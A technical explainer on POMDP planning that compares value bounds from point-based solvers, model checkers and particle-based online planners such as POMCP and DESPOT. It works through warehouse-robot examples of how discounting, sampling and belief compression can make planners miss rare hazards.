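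The factor is as large as 400 partly because the general formula allows for the worst reward at every step. If failure ends the run, the agent incurs the penalty at most once. Two plans can then differ in value by at most $M + r/(1-\gamma)$, and as the penalty grows, the bound approaches 20$d$ instead of 400$d$. It still doesn't fall to zero, and it still limits only the discounted failure probability.

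### Upper bounds from imaginary information

A solver can measure its error instead of relying on a worst-case formula if it also has an upper bound on the best value. Solvers usually get this bound by computing what the agent could achieve with information it won't actually have.

If the warehouse robot could always see the lane, it would cross an empty lane at once and earn 10. If the lane were occupied, it would wait, then cross if the forklift had gone, earning 5 on average. At a hazard probability of 0.25, this gives an upper bound of 8.75. QMDP makes a slightly weaker assumption, that the robot must choose its current action without seeing the lane but will see everything from the next step onwards. Waiting then earns 9 if the lane is empty and 5 if it is occupied, for an average of 8.

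The fast informed bound gives the robot less extra information. In effect, the robot learns which state it has just left, but it must still choose its next action from the sensor reading. If the lane was empty before the wait, the best response is to cross after a clear reading, which is worth 5.2. If the lane was occupied, even a clear reading leaves a hazard probability of 0.2, so the robot turns back and earns 0. The average is 3.9, much closer to the true value of 2.4.

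A lower bound of 2.4 comes with a plan that earns at least 2.4. An upper bound of 8 shows that no plan earns more than 8, but every plan may earn far less. A policy that picks actions by their upper bounds can therefore earn much less than those bounds.

Suppose, for example, that taking the reading lowers the robot's reward by 1, and that the robot can also wait without a reading at no penalty. QMDP assumes the robot will see the lane at the next step either way, so it scores waiting without a reading at 8 and waiting with one at 7. The robot therefore waits without a reading, still can't see the lane, and turns back with nothing. Taking the reading would have earned an average of 1.4. If there were no limit on waiting, QMDP would make the robot wait forever, because at every step it would assume the robot will see the lane at the next one.

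Endless waiting is at least safe, but QMDP can also choose unsafe actions. Suppose a robot is about to enter a forked tunnel where one branch has collapsed and there is no room to turn round. QMDP scores entry as if the robot will know which branch is open once it is inside, so it assigns no value to getting a map at the entrance. If the branches are equally likely to be open, the robot drives into the collapsed one half the time. QMDP is more suitable where sensors report regularly whatever the agent does, and engineers have used it in aircraft collision avoidance.

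Looking further ahead before applying QMDP reduces its optimism. Tan and Xu (2026), in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, prove that QMDP's error shrinks geometrically with the number of steps over which the planner searches real beliefs. If each step multiplies the error by 0.95, halving it takes 14 steps and reducing it by 90% takes 45. Deeper search also increases the error from random sampling, so for a fixed number of simulations, their total error bound first falls and then rises as depth increases. They also show that QMDP is exact for the part of the value that is linear in the belief, so all of its error comes from the remaining part, which depends on how uncertain the agent is.

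### Searching where the bounds disagree

Heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), which Smith and Simmons introduced in 2004, keeps both bounds and uses the gap between them to choose beliefs. Its lower bound is a set of alpha vectors. Its upper bound is a list of beliefs with an upper value for each. The true value function is convex, so a straight line between two of these points never passes below it. For the warehouse robot, the line from 10 at a hazard probability of 0 to 5 at a probability of 1 gives an upper bound of 9.4 at 0.125. A backup at 0.25 lowers the bound there to 2.4. The line from 10 at 0 to this new point then gives an upper bound of 6.2 at 0.125, where the true value is 3.8.

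*Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* describes the second version of HSVI, which runs a series of trials from the initial belief. At each belief, the solver takes the action with the highest upper bound. If that action is worse than its bound suggests, exploring it lowers the bound until another action's is higher. The solver then follows the observation that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty, which depends on the observation's probability and on the gap between the bounds at the belief it leads to. At the end of each trial, the solver updates both bounds at the beliefs it visited.

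A trial ends when the gap at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon\gamma^{-t}$. The permitted gap grows with depth because discounting reduces the effect of distant errors on the value at the initial belief. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.95, the permitted gap exceeds 1,000 from step 135, so the solver can meet its target without checking whether a failure with a penalty of 1,000 could occur that late in the run.

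SARSOP, which Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee published in 2008, concentrates on beliefs that the agent would reach under an optimal policy. That policy isn't known in advance, so SARSOP uses its bounds to rule out actions. If an action's upper bound is below another action's lower bound, the first action cannot be optimal, and SARSOP stops exploring the beliefs it leads to. This saves a great deal of computation, but SARSOP does little to improve its plans for beliefs that an optimal policy would not reach, and a real robot may end up at one of those beliefs if its model is wrong.

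When HSVI or SARSOP finishes, the gap at the initial belief is a proven limit on how much value the policy loses. This limit is more useful than the PBVI formula because it doesn't require knowing $d$, and more computing time can reduce the gap. But it still applies to a discounted total, so it can be badly misleading when used to support a safety claim.

In 2024 tests, *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* ran SARSOP on a task of reaching a target in a 20-by-20 grid with five obstacles. With a discount factor of 0.95, SARSOP's bounds on the probability of success were 0.028 and 0.049, but the highest achievable probability was between 0.782 and 0.783. If the target had been a failure state, the upper bound would have implied that no policy could fail more than 4.9% of the time, when some policy fails 78% of the time. Raising the discount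 factor to 0.99999 fixed the error on this grid. On a refuelling task, however, the same change left SARSOP with bounds of 0.20 and 0.98 after 15 minutes.

### Bounds on reaching a bad state

Model checkers are programs that test whether a mathematical model has a formally stated property. For POMDPs, they usually compute the undiscounted probability of ever reaching a set of states, because discounting understates late failures, as Bork, Junges and colleagues note in *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (2020).

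Model checkers get one bound by evaluating a real policy and the other by giving the decision-maker extra information. What each bound proves depends on the question:

| Quantity | Evaluating a real policy proves that | Giving extra information proves that |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of reaching a goal | some policy succeeds at least this often | no policy succeeds more often |
| Lowest probability of reaching a bad state | some policy fails at most this often | no policy fails less often |
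| Highest probability of reaching a bad state | some policy fails at least this often | no policy fails more often |

The middle row applies to a robot designer who needs one safe policy, and evaluating that policy provides the certificate. The last row applies to decision-makers the designer doesn't control, such as an intruder trying to enter a building. In that case, the bound that allows extra information is the one that proves safety, because it covers every strategy the intruder could use.

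Norman, Parker and Zou (2017), in *Verification and control of partially observable probabilistic systems*, added both calculations to the model checker PRISM. Their method lays a regular grid over the beliefs, estimates values between grid points by interpolation, and extracts a policy. It then calculates how that policy performs in the original POMDP. If the bounds are too far apart, the user can try a finer grid, but Norman and colleagues point out that nobody can predict the size of the gap and that a slightly finer grid can even widen it.

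One of their examples is a robot in a maze of 14 locations that can see only the walls around it. On the coarsest grid, the bounds on the lowest expected number of moves to the target were 4.38 and infinity. The upper bound was infinite because the extracted policy had some chance of never reaching the target, a risk that the optimistic bound of 4.38 did not reflect. With 501 grid points, both bounds were 5.31.

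Their largest model had 59,287 states and described a device that prevents secret information from leaking through the timing of messages. PRISM calculated that an eavesdropper could guess a secret bit within a time limit with a probability between 0.531 and 0.532. A smaller model, with 22,406 states, described six cryptographers trying to learn whether one of them paid for dinner without revealing who. The bounds on one cryptographer's chance of identifying the payer were 0.2 and 1.0, and the upper bound was useless because no probability exceeds 1.0. Norman and colleagues attribute the looser bounds to the number of states that look alike, which was up to 852 in the cryptographers' model and up to 3 in the larger model.

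Interpolation has the same effect as telling the agent which of several neighbouring grid beliefs is the right one. In a privacy protocol, that can reveal the secret. The 2020 results for the model checker Storm fit this explanation. For six cryptographers, Storm explored the finitely many real beliefs and found the exact answer of 0.2 in about eight seconds. With a grid and a half-hour time limit, its upper bound was still 0.94.

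Interpolation cannot provide the lower bound on a maximum, because the true value may lie below the interpolated line. *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (Bork, Katoen and Quatmann, 2022) uses two other methods. A cut-off stops exploring at some belief and uses the value of following a simple policy from there. Clipping replaces a belief with a nearby one and lowers the resulting value to account for the difference. Suppose the hazard probability is 0.26 and the nearest grid belief has 0.25. The actual belief contains 98.7% of the grid belief, so if the value is a probability of success, it is at least 98.7% of the value at the grid belief. Their program handled models with tens of thousands of states, and most of its lower bounds were within 10% of the true value.

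Bork and colleagues also give a three-state example in which a bound close to 1 cannot establish an almost-sure property. The agent must prepare and then act, but it can't see whether the preparation has worked. If it acts after $n$ attempts at preparation, it succeeds with probability $1 - (1/2)^n$. Policies can therefore get arbitrarily close to probability 1, but every policy that eventually acts has some chance of failure. They recommend dedicated methods for almost-sure questions.

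### Heuristic search without discounting

HSVI can't simply set its discount factor to 1, because the permitted gap would no longer grow with depth and a trial might never end. Loops also keep upper bounds high. If a robot can wait and return to the same belief, an upper bound of 1 there stays at 1, because the backup computes the value of waiting from that same bound.

*Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) introduces HSVI-RP, a solver that changes the search by merging repeated beliefs into a graph, favouring actions and observations it has rarely tried, and increasing its depth limit only when progress stalls. Every ten trials, it also recalculates the upper bounds. It holds the values at the edge of the explored graph fixed, resets all the others to their lower bounds, and lets them rise until they stop changing. This prevents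 upper bounds in a loop from staying too high only because they are computed from one another.

Both bounds are valid whenever the user stops the solver. The lower bound converges to the true value if some optimal policy needs only finite memory. The upper bound may never converge, which is unavoidable for at least some problems because the general question is undecidable. The 2024 tests compared HSVI-RP with PRISM and Storm on the highest probability of reaching a target:

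| Problem | States | PRISM | Storm | HSVI-RP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid with an obstacle | 17 | 0.21–1.0 | 0.928–0.984 | 0.928 |
| Information-transfer protocol | 125 | 0.125–0.189 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Refuelling on a 6×6 grid | 208 | 0.67–0.72 | 0.672–0.687 | 0.672 |
| Four cryptographers | 1,972 | 0.33–0.77 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Collecting rock samples | 6,553 | none | 0.63–0.75 | 0.75 |
| Refuelling on a 20×20 grid | 6,834 | none | 0.144–0.999 | 0.328–0.999 |

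HSVI-RP solved the rock-sampling problem with 770 beliefs in 2.8 seconds, whereas Storm used two million beliefs and about 20 minutes to compute a lower bound of 0.63. The number of states is a poor guide to difficulty, though. The larger refuelling task has only slightly more states than the rock-sampling problem, but HSVI-RP's upper and lower bounds for it were still 0.67 apart. The user would know that the policy reaches the target at least 32.8% of the time, but not whether another policy could almost always succeed.

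### When a calculation stops too early

These proofs assume that the computed probabilities are correct. Model checkers often compute probabilities by repeated updates, and the obvious rule is to stop when an update changes the result very little. The result can still be far from the true probability at that point. Suppose a machine fails with probability 0.0000001 at each step, finishes safely with the same probability, and otherwise continues. Its probability of eventually failing is 0.5. A calculation that starts at zero changes by only 0.0000001 in its first update, so a program that stops at changes below 0.000001 would report a failure probability of 0.0000001.

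Bork and colleagues avoid this by using optimistic value iteration in Storm. The program guesses a value slightly above its current estimate and tests whether an update lowers the guess everywhere. If it does, the guess is a proven upper bound. Storm's results for its simplified models have a guaranteed relative precision of one in a million. Relative precision remains useful for rare failures, whereas an absolute error of one in a million would be a thousand times larger than a failure probability of one in a billion.

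The proof that HSVI-RP's upper bounds are valid assumes that the values have finished rising during each recalculation. If a program stops a recalculation slightly too early, the upper bound it reports may be slightly too low.

### Keeping a yes-or-no requirement

A point-based solver can also enforce a safety requirement separately from the reward. In *Point-Based Policy Synthesis for POMDPs with Boolean and Quantitative Objectives*, Wang, Chaudhuri and Kavraki (2019) require every belief the robot reaches to have a collision probability below one threshold. The robot must also finish at a belief where the probability that it has achieved its goal is above another threshold. Both conditions must hold for every possible sequence of observations within a fixed number of steps.

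Wang and colleagues' solver first uses a logic solver to find a policy that meets the requirement, then improves its reward with point-based backups. An ordinary backup attaches the highest-valued existing plan to each observation, but this solver considers only plans that meet the requirement from the belief that follows the observation. If none does, it calls the logic solver to look for a new one, and if that fails too, it rejects the action. Wang and colleagues prove that no improvement step lowers the value at any belief in the solver's set, and that every policy it produces meets the requirement, even when having too few beliefs in the set reduces the reward.

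The bound on reward loss is similar to PBVI's. For a task of at most $h$ steps, the bound is $h(R_{\max}-R_{\min})d$ plus a second term for the conflict between earning reward and meeting the requirement. Adding beliefs can reduce the first term to zero but may not change the second.

Wang and colleagues compared their solver with SARSOP on a task in which a robot chases and tags a moving target. SARSOP's policy earned an average reward of −6.02, but it never reached a belief that gave the robot more than a 0.539 probability of being able to tag the target. With a required probability of 0.6, their solver earned −6.87. In a simulated kitchen with three obstacles and more than 100,000 states, their solver took about an hour and used 474 beliefs. When they stopped it from exploring new beliefs, it finished in five minutes with 64 beliefs and still met the requirement, but its average reward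 fell from −16.9 to −31.8.

The requirement limits the collision probability at each belief, but may not limit the probability over a whole run. If the model lets the robot continue after a collision and keeps no record of it, a 1% limit at each of 20 steps could allow a total risk of almost 20%. A designer can prevent this by making collisions permanent in the model, so that each belief includes the probability of an earlier collision.

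Wang and colleagues also tested a policy on a real robot that had to fetch a can from a table. In one of ten runs, the camera system missed a wet-floor sign and the robot entered an unsafe state. They note that the policy allows for such errors and keeps their probability below the required threshold. However, they had estimated the camera's error rates from only 100 detections. An error that occurs 1% of the time has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 detections, in which case the solver would have planned as if it could not happen.

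## What can planners that sample possible futures overlook?

Point-based solvers store a probability for every state in each belief they use, which becomes impractical when a model has millions of states. Online planners avoid this by simulating a limited number of possible futures from the current belief before each action. Many represent the belief as a set of sampled states, called particles. If 300 of 10,000 particles have a forklift in the lane, the planner estimates the hazard probability at 3%. A state with no particles gets an estimated probability of zero, even if it is possible and dangerous.

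### How POMCP, DESPOT and POMCPOW search

POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning), which Silver and Veness introduced in 2010, needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state, observation and reward. It builds a tree of possible histories, in which actions and observations alternate. The general method is Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS. Each simulation starts from a randomly chosen particle, and Kong and Indelman (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, divide it into four stages:

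1. Selection: the planner moves down the tree. At each history $h$, it takes the action with the highest value of $\hat Q(h,a) + c\sqrt{\ln N(h)/N(h,a)}$. Here $\hat Q$ is the action's average total reward so far, $N$ counts visits, and the second term is a bonus for actions the planner has rarely tried.
2. Expansion: when the simulation reaches a history that is not in the tree, the planner adds it.
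3. Simulation: from there, the planner follows a simple policy, often a random one, until the end of the planning horizon.
4. Backup: the planner adds up the rewards and updates the averages and counts along the path.

Suppose the warehouse robot's planner has simulated crossing 900 times, with an average of 5, and turning back 100 times, with an average of 0. With $c$ = 100, the scores are 5 + 8.8 for crossing and 0 + 26.3 for turning back, so the next simulation tries turning back. When time runs out, the robot takes the action with the highest average. It then receives a real observation, and the particles that POMCP stored under that action and observation become the new belief.

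DESPOT, which Somani and colleagues published in 2013, draws a fixed set of scenarios before it compares any plans. A scenario is a starting state and a list of random numbers that settle every later chance event, so within a scenario the same actions always lead to the same result. This makes comparisons less noisy, because every plan is tested against the same random numbers. But if DESPOT draws 500 scenarios, an event with a 0.1% chance of occurring in each one will be missing from all of them in 61% of planning calls, and every plan will then look free of that risk. DESPOT can also penalise large plans to avoid overfitting the sampled scenarios, but this doesn't bring back an event that no scenario contains.

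Both planners need simulated observations to repeat. If a sensor reports distance as a continuous number, no two simulated readings match, so every branch below the first step holds one particle. The planner then evaluates later actions as if the state were known, much as QMDP does, and assigns no value to gathering information. *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (Lim, Becker and colleagues, 2022) reports this pattern in tests with one second of planning per step. On a submarine-hunting task with continuous observations, POMCP scored 30.0, close to QMDP's 28.0, while POMCPOW, a planner designed for continuous spaces, scored 73.5. On a task where a robot must visit a well-lit area to locate itself, POMCP scored −14.9 and POMCPOW scored 60.6.

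POMCPOW, which Sunberg and Kochenderfer introduced in 2018, uses progressive widening to limit the number of observation branches after each action to $kN^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of times the planner has tried that action at that node. With $k$ = 8 and $\alpha$ = 0.5, the limit is 80 branches after 100 tries and 800 after 10,000. POMCPOW also applies progressive widening to continuous actions. When a node is at its limit, a new simulation joins an existing branch. The planner adds the simulation's state to that branch as a particle, weighted by how likely the state was to produce the branch's observation. The tree still contains only a sample of the possible observations, so it may omit an unusual one that signals danger.

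### The chance of missing a hazard

Suppose a state has probability $p$ under the current belief. One random particle misses it with probability $1-p$, so $N$ independent particles all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^N .$$

If an outcome has probability $p$ = 0.0001, a planner that samples 10,000 independent particles has about a 37% chance of missing it entirely. Getting that chance below 0.1% takes about 69,000 particles, or about 6.9 million if $p$ = 0.000001.

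Suppose the warehouse floor has an open hatch with probability 0.0001, crossing a closed hatch earns 10, and falling in costs 1,000,000. Crossing has an expected value of about −90, so a robot following the exact plan turns back. With 10,000 particles, there is a 37% chance that none of them has an open hatch. The planner then values crossing at 10, and the robot crosses. This would happen just as often if the penalty were ten times larger, because the planner would still estimate the probability of falling as zero. Planners with explicit cost limits have the same problem if they estimate the cost from particles.

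The robot still rarely falls, because the planner often misses a hazard only when that hazard is unlikely. The probability that the hatch is open and the planner misses it is $p(1-p)^N$, or about 0.0037% here. For a single hazard state, this probability is at most about $0.37/N$ for any $p$. That may be acceptable for a cleaning robot, but lowering the bound to one in a billion per decision would take about 370 million particles.

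The risk grows when there are many different hazards. If there are 1,000, each with probability 0.0001 and each requiring a different response, the chance that one is present but none of 10,000 particles represents it is about 3.7%. Tan and Xu describe a more extreme case, in which an object may be in any of $K$ places. The probability that $J$ particles all miss its true location is $(1-1/K)^J$. With 10,000 places and 10,000 particles, they miss it about 37% of the time.

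Beliefs deeper in the tree get fewer samples. With 4 actions and 10 equally likely observations, 10,000 simulations spread evenly leave about 6 at each belief two steps ahead. If an action there causes a failure 1% of the time, 6 trials of that action have a 94% chance of showing no failure. A planner that favors promising actions would simulate them more often, but even 100 trials would show no failure 37% of the time. Replanning after each step gives the robot a full set of simulations at its new belief, but by then it may be too late to turn back.

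### When particles run out

Particles can also disappear as the robot gathers real observations. In the simplest filter, the planner simulates each particle one step forward and keeps only those whose simulated observation matches the real one. If 6,000 of POMCP's 10,000 simulations took the action that the robot then takes, and the real observation had a 1% probability, only about 60 particles remain to represent the new belief. If none match, the planner has no belief. Programmers often add slightly altered copies of the surviving particles, but Lim and colleagues note that such fixes depend on the task and rarely solve the problem completely.

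A weighted filter keeps every particle and multiplies its weight by the probability of the real observation given that particle's state. After a few steps, a handful of particles usually carry most of the weight. The filter then resamples by copying heavy particles and dropping most of the light ones. A state that looks unlikely now can therefore vanish even if later evidence would have supported it.

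Suppose the hatch stays open or closed for the whole run, and a sensor reports its position correctly 80% of the time. The initial probability that it is open is 0.0001, and none of the 10,000 particles has it open. After ten reports in a row that it is open, the correct probability is 99%. The filter's estimate is still zero because reweighting cannot produce a particle with the hatch open, so the planner treats all ten reports as false.

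A particle set can leave out possible states, so a planner can't use it to prove that a property holds with probability 1. A shield therefore has to track the belief support, the set of all possible states, separately from the particles.

Under stronger assumptions, the effect of past filter errors gradually fades. Tan and Xu assume some minimum amount of random mixing between states at every step, and some minimum probability for every observation in every state. The hatch violates the mixing assumption because it never moves. On a small test problem that meets both assumptions, increasing the number of particles from 8 to 512 reduced the filtering error from 0.144 to 0.012. The proven error term shrinks far more slowly. With that problem's parameters, halving it would take more than 100 billion times as many particles.

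Importance sampling gives dangerous states more particles than their probability alone would. If a planner draws particles from a distribution $Q$ instead of the true belief $P$, it weights each one by $P/Q$. Half the particles could start with the hatch open, each with a weight of 0.0002, and half with it closed, each with a weight of about 2. The weighted estimate is still correct on average, but ten particles now reduce the chance of missing the open hatch to 0.1%. Lim and colleagues note that in 2019 Luo and colleagues extended the analysis of DESPOT to scenarios sampled this way.

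Importance sampling helps little with hazards nobody thought of, because the designer has to know in advance which states are dangerous. Ordinary resampling also removes most of the extra particles that importance sampling places in those states. If the filter resamples 10,000 particles in proportion to their weights, on average only one will have the hatch open.

### Guarantees in the limit and after a finite search

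POMCP's original guarantee is that its value estimates converge to the optimal values in discrete problems as the number of simulations goes to infinity. The exploration bonus keeps the search from permanently abandoning any action. But the guarantee does not bound the error after any finite number of simulations.

Other guarantees hold with high probability after a finite search. DESPOT has such a guarantee, but its bound depends on the number of possible observations, so it doesn't cover continuous sensors. Lim and colleagues proved a bound without that dependence. They define a fully observed problem whose states are sets of $C$ weighted particles. To simulate a step, the planner randomly picks one particle to generate an observation, moves all $C$ particles forward, and reweights them by that observation. If $C$ is large enough, the best achievable value of each action in this problem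 is close to its value in the original POMDP.

The proof uses an imaginary search algorithm that is too slow for practical use. With probability at least $1-\delta$, its estimates are within $\lambda/(1-\gamma)$ of the optimal values in both problems, so those values are within $2\lambda/(1-\gamma)$ of each other. This requires

$$C = \max\left\{\left(\frac{4V_{\max}d_\infty}{\lambda}\right)^2,\; \frac{64V_{\max}^2}{\lambda^2}\left(D\ln\frac{24|A|^{(D+1)/D}V_{\max}^2D}{\lambda^2}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)\right\},$$

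where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, $D$ the number of steps and $|A|$ the number of actions. The theorem assumes that $D$ and $|A|$ are finite, that rewards are bounded, and that the planner can simulate the model and calculate observation probabilities. It also covers only beliefs that the agent can reach by Bayes' rule from its initial belief.

The remaining assumption is that $d_\infty$ is finite. This number limits how much more likely a sequence of observations can be under a particular sequence of states than it is overall. It is large when a rare state produces a distinctive signal. If an alarm sounds only when the hatch is open, and the hatch is open with probability 0.0001, the alarm is 10,000 times as likely in that state as it is overall.

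The theorem's main attraction is that its formula doesn't depend directly on the number of states. But the required number of particles can be enormous. With values up to 100, three actions, ten steps and $\gamma$ = 0.95, an error of at most 1 with 99% confidence requires about 240 billion particles. If $d_\infty$ is 10,000, it requires about 26 quadrillion. Lim and colleagues found that modest numbers often work well in practice, so the theorem is more useful for explaining why particle planning can work than for choosing the number of particles.

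If the failure penalty dominates $V_{\max}$, making the permitted extra failure probability ten times smaller requires at least 100 times as many particles, however large the penalty is.

Lim and colleagues also prove that a robot that plans repeatedly can get within any chosen ε of the optimal value if it uses a near-optimal planner for the particle problem and updates its real belief exactly between planning calls. That second condition is a strong assumption, because the method is meant for problems where exact updates are impractical. In their own experiments, Lim and colleagues updated the belief with a separate filter that used more particles than the planner did, which the theorem does not cover. The ten ignored alarms show what can go wrong when updates are not exact. The planner starts from a belief in which the hatch can't be open, and searching longer doesn't change that belief.

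The particle theorem also applies only to planners that have their own finite-time guarantee, which POMCP lacked. POMCP's choice of action depends on earlier results, and the policy whose rewards it averages changes as the search continues, so standard formulas for independent samples don't apply. Tan and Xu avoid this by analysing a search that chooses actions independently of earlier results, so their guarantee doesn't cover POMCP's selection rule.

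In May 2026, Kong and Indelman proved a finite-time bound for a modified POMCP. They replace the logarithm in the exploration bonus with a power of the visit count, so that the bonus is proportional to $N(h)^{1/4}/\sqrt{N(h,a)}$ in the version they tested. After $n$ simulations, the error in the estimated value of the current belief is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$n^{-(1-\eta)}\left(\frac{2\beta}{\delta}\right)^{1/\xi},$$

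where $\eta$, $\beta$ and $\xi$ are constants. With $\eta$ = 1/2, four times as many simulations halve the bound. High confidence is expensive. With $\xi$ = 2, going from 90% to 99.9% makes the bound ten times larger. The constant $\beta$ also depends on the gap between the best and second-best actions and on the probability of the rarest observation, and a designer may know neither.

For continuous observations, Kong and Indelman group nearby readings into cells and replace each reading with the centre of its cell. This adds a second error term, which shrinks as the number of cells grows. The proof assumes that similar readings lead to similar beliefs and that similar beliefs have similar values. If a tiny change in a sensor's reading separated safe from dangerous, the bound would be very loose or the assumption would fail.

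On a one-dimensional navigation task with rewards between 0 and 1, the method scored 6.04 over ten steps, and POMCPOW scored 6.09. For a three-step plan and 5,000 simulations, the bound on the value error at 90% confidence was 2.02. The total discounted reward of such a plan can't exceed 2.85, so the bound is little help in judging the plan's quality. The analysis also takes the particle beliefs as given, so it doesn't account for a hazard missing from the initial particles.

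A high-probability guarantee can fail even if all its assumptions hold. If a robot plans 1,000 times with 99% confidence per planning call, the error could exceed the bound in up to about ten calls on average.

### Bounds that hold whenever the search stops

A planner can do better if it has the model's exact probabilities and not just a simulator. Barenboim and Indelman's *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Guarantees* (2023) uses those probabilities to track how much of the future the search has covered. The planner records each distinct sequence of states, actions and observations and counts its probability once. To calculate an upper bound, it assumes the best possible result for everything it has not seen, and to calculate a lower bound, it assumes the worst.

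Suppose the recorded futures for a fixed plan have a total probability of 0.99 and contribute 6 to its expected value. If every other future has a value between −100 and 10, the plan's expected value is between 6 − 1 = 5 and 6 + 0.1 = 6.1. Under the model, these bounds are certain no matter how the planner chose its samples or when it stops searching. If another action has an upper bound of 4, the planner can rule it out. Once only one action remains, that action is optimal and the planner can stop early.

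Tracking the probability of futures the search has not covered also protects against missed hazards. If the recorded futures include failures with a total probability of 0.2%, and the uncovered futures have a total probability of 1%, then the plan's failure probability is between 0.2% and 1.2%. The probability of an open hatch that no simulation included is part of that 1%. An ordinary particle estimate would be about 0.2%, because it is calculated as if the missing futures were similar to the sampled ones.

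Covering enough of the possible futures gets harder as plans get longer. If each step has ten equally likely combinations of next state and observation, covering 99% of the probability takes 99,000 sequences for a five-step plan and 990 trillion for a fifteen-step plan. The method is therefore most useful for short plans or problems where a few futures carry most of the probability. It also requires discrete states and observations.

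In the 2023 experiments, planners with one second per step chose the action with the highest lower bound. On a five-step version of a task where an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors, this raised POMCP's average total reward from 2.18 to 3.01 and DESPOT's from 2.82 to 3.74. The search trees and samples were the same with and without the bounds, so the gain came from using the bounds to choose the action. Results did not improve on a larger task, in which a robot chases a target using laser sensors, because the search could not cover enough futures in one second to tell the actions apart.

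Barenboim and Indelman (2025), in *Online POMDP Planning with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees*, tightened the bounds and used them to direct the search as well. They prove that a search that always follows the highest upper bound for actions and the widest gap for observations, with a matching rule for states, finds the optimal value in finite time. Their practical version samples states and observations as POMCP does. On fifteen-step tasks, the average totals were:

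| Task | POMCP | Bounds for the final choice only | Bounds for search and choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger behind a door | −5.59 | −1.05 | 1.53 |
| Collecting rock samples | 5.69 | 7.86 | 8.50 |
| Deciding when to feed a baby | −12.49 | −12.13 | −11.97 |
| Navigating to a goal | 68.45 | 62.37 | 61.21 |

Using the bounds reduced the reward on the navigation task. Choosing the action with the highest lower bound is cautious, and when the intervals are wide, the planner can reject a better action because the search has covered fewer of its possible futures.

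Calculating the bounds adds little work to DESPOT, but in POMCP the extra work at each node grows with the number of observation branches. Proving that an action is optimal takes much longer than choosing a good one, and Barenboim and Indelman capped the proof runs at an hour. When the bounds directed the search, the time needed for a proof grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. POMCP's usual exploration was far less efficient, even with a much larger exploration bonus, because it too rarely revisited actions that might still have been optimal.

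These bounds also assume that the probabilities in the current belief are exact. If a robot updates its belief with a particle filter and no remaining particle has the hatch open, the calculation gives correct bounds for the wrong starting belief. The planner then assigns an open hatch zero probability instead of counting it among the futures it has not yet examined.

### What "safe" means when a planner skips replanning

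Another way to save time is to ignore some observations during the search. Kong and Indelman (2026), in *Open-loop POMDP Simplification and Safe Skipping of Replanning with Formal Performance Guarantees*, calculate two bounds on the value of each action. They get the lower bound by making the agent ignore its observations at certain steps, and the upper bound by letting it see the true state at those steps. Both versions of the problem are easier to solve than the original. If one action's lower bound is above every other action's upper bound, that action is the best one in the original problem. Otherwise, the planner restores observations at some of the steps and tries again.

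On a navigation task with obstacles and noisy position signals, this reduced the average computing time for ten-step runs from 346 to 21 seconds, and the average reward barely changed (12.50 compared with 12.64). A version based on POMCP earned 7.53 with 0.05 seconds of planning, while ordinary POMCP needed 2.5 seconds to earn 7.46. Because the planners estimate the bounds from samples, in practice the guarantee is only probabilistic for the first version and holds only in the limit for the POMCP version.

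The same work, from April 2026, introduces "safe skipping of replanning". While the robot carries out one action, the planner checks whether it can already determine the next one for every observation in a chosen set. If the real observation is in that set, the robot takes the next action without replanning; otherwise, it replans. Skipping is "safe" in the sense that the robot takes the same action replanning would have chosen and so loses no value, but this doesn't guarantee that the action avoids hazards.

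In the navigation task, hitting an obstacle subtracts 30 from the reward and reaching the goal adds 200, so the optimal plan may accept some risk of collision to reach the goal sooner. Skipping a step does not remove that risk. Kong and Indelman attribute most of the variation in reward on this task to a single collision in 100 runs. A designer who wants to limit collisions has to add that limit separately.

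The check is also hard to pass when observations are informative. Suppose a reading's probability ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the reading and the state. The planner can then skip one replanning step only if the best action's lower bound is at least 16 times the next-best action's upper bound. If the chosen set includes only readings with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.8, the required ratio drops to about 2.6.

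The proof assumes positive values, so it is awkward to use with large failure penalties. A designer can add a constant to make every value positive, but this brings the ratio between actions closer to 1. For example, with a penalty of 100, adding 100 turns values of 5 and −20 into 105 and 80, a ratio of about 1.3.

In a tunnel-navigation test where the set contained the four most likely observations, the robot skipped replanning in 24% of steps. Its average reward was 231.3, compared with 235.7 when it always replanned. Total elapsed time fell by only 4%, from 240.6 to 230.7 seconds, while total planning time rose from 90.6 to 220.6 seconds, much of it while the robot was moving. With a sampled planner, skipping also gives up the new samples that another search would draw, which might include a hazard that the previous search missed.

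## What is lost when the agent's uncertainty is compressed?

Belief compression replaces a belief with a shorter description that discards some information. A set of particles is one such description. Other methods round small probabilities to zero, ignore correlations, or summarise thousands of probabilities in a few numbers. The danger depends more on which information is discarded than on how much.

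Suppose an agent's belief gives a 2% probability to a hazard. Acting has a reward of 1 if the hazard is absent and −100 if it is present, and declining has a reward of 0. The expected reward of acting is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02, so an exact planner declines. A planner that rounds every probability below 5% down to zero calculates an expected reward of 1, so it acts and fails in 2% of such cases. A much larger error can leave the decision unchanged. If the planner replaced a hazard probability of 30% with 80%, it would still decline, which is the right choice whenever the probability is above 1/101, or about 1%.

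### Why a lost state stays lost

*Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) calls the two halves of a belief update the prediction step, which applies the transition model, and the correction step, which applies Bayes' rule to the new observation.

The correction step can't raise a state's probability from zero, because zero times anything is zero. This is why ten reports in a row could not make the belief assign any probability to an open hatch once no particle had it open. If a sensor never gives false alarms, even one alarm is impossible under the rounded belief, and the update divides zero by zero, which at least reveals that something has gone wrong.

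Only the prediction step can make the state's probability nonzero again, and only if the model has a transition into it from a state that still has some probability. In the warehouse, a forklift can enter an empty lane at any time, so if the planner wrongly rounds the hazard probability to zero, the next prediction raises it to 10%.

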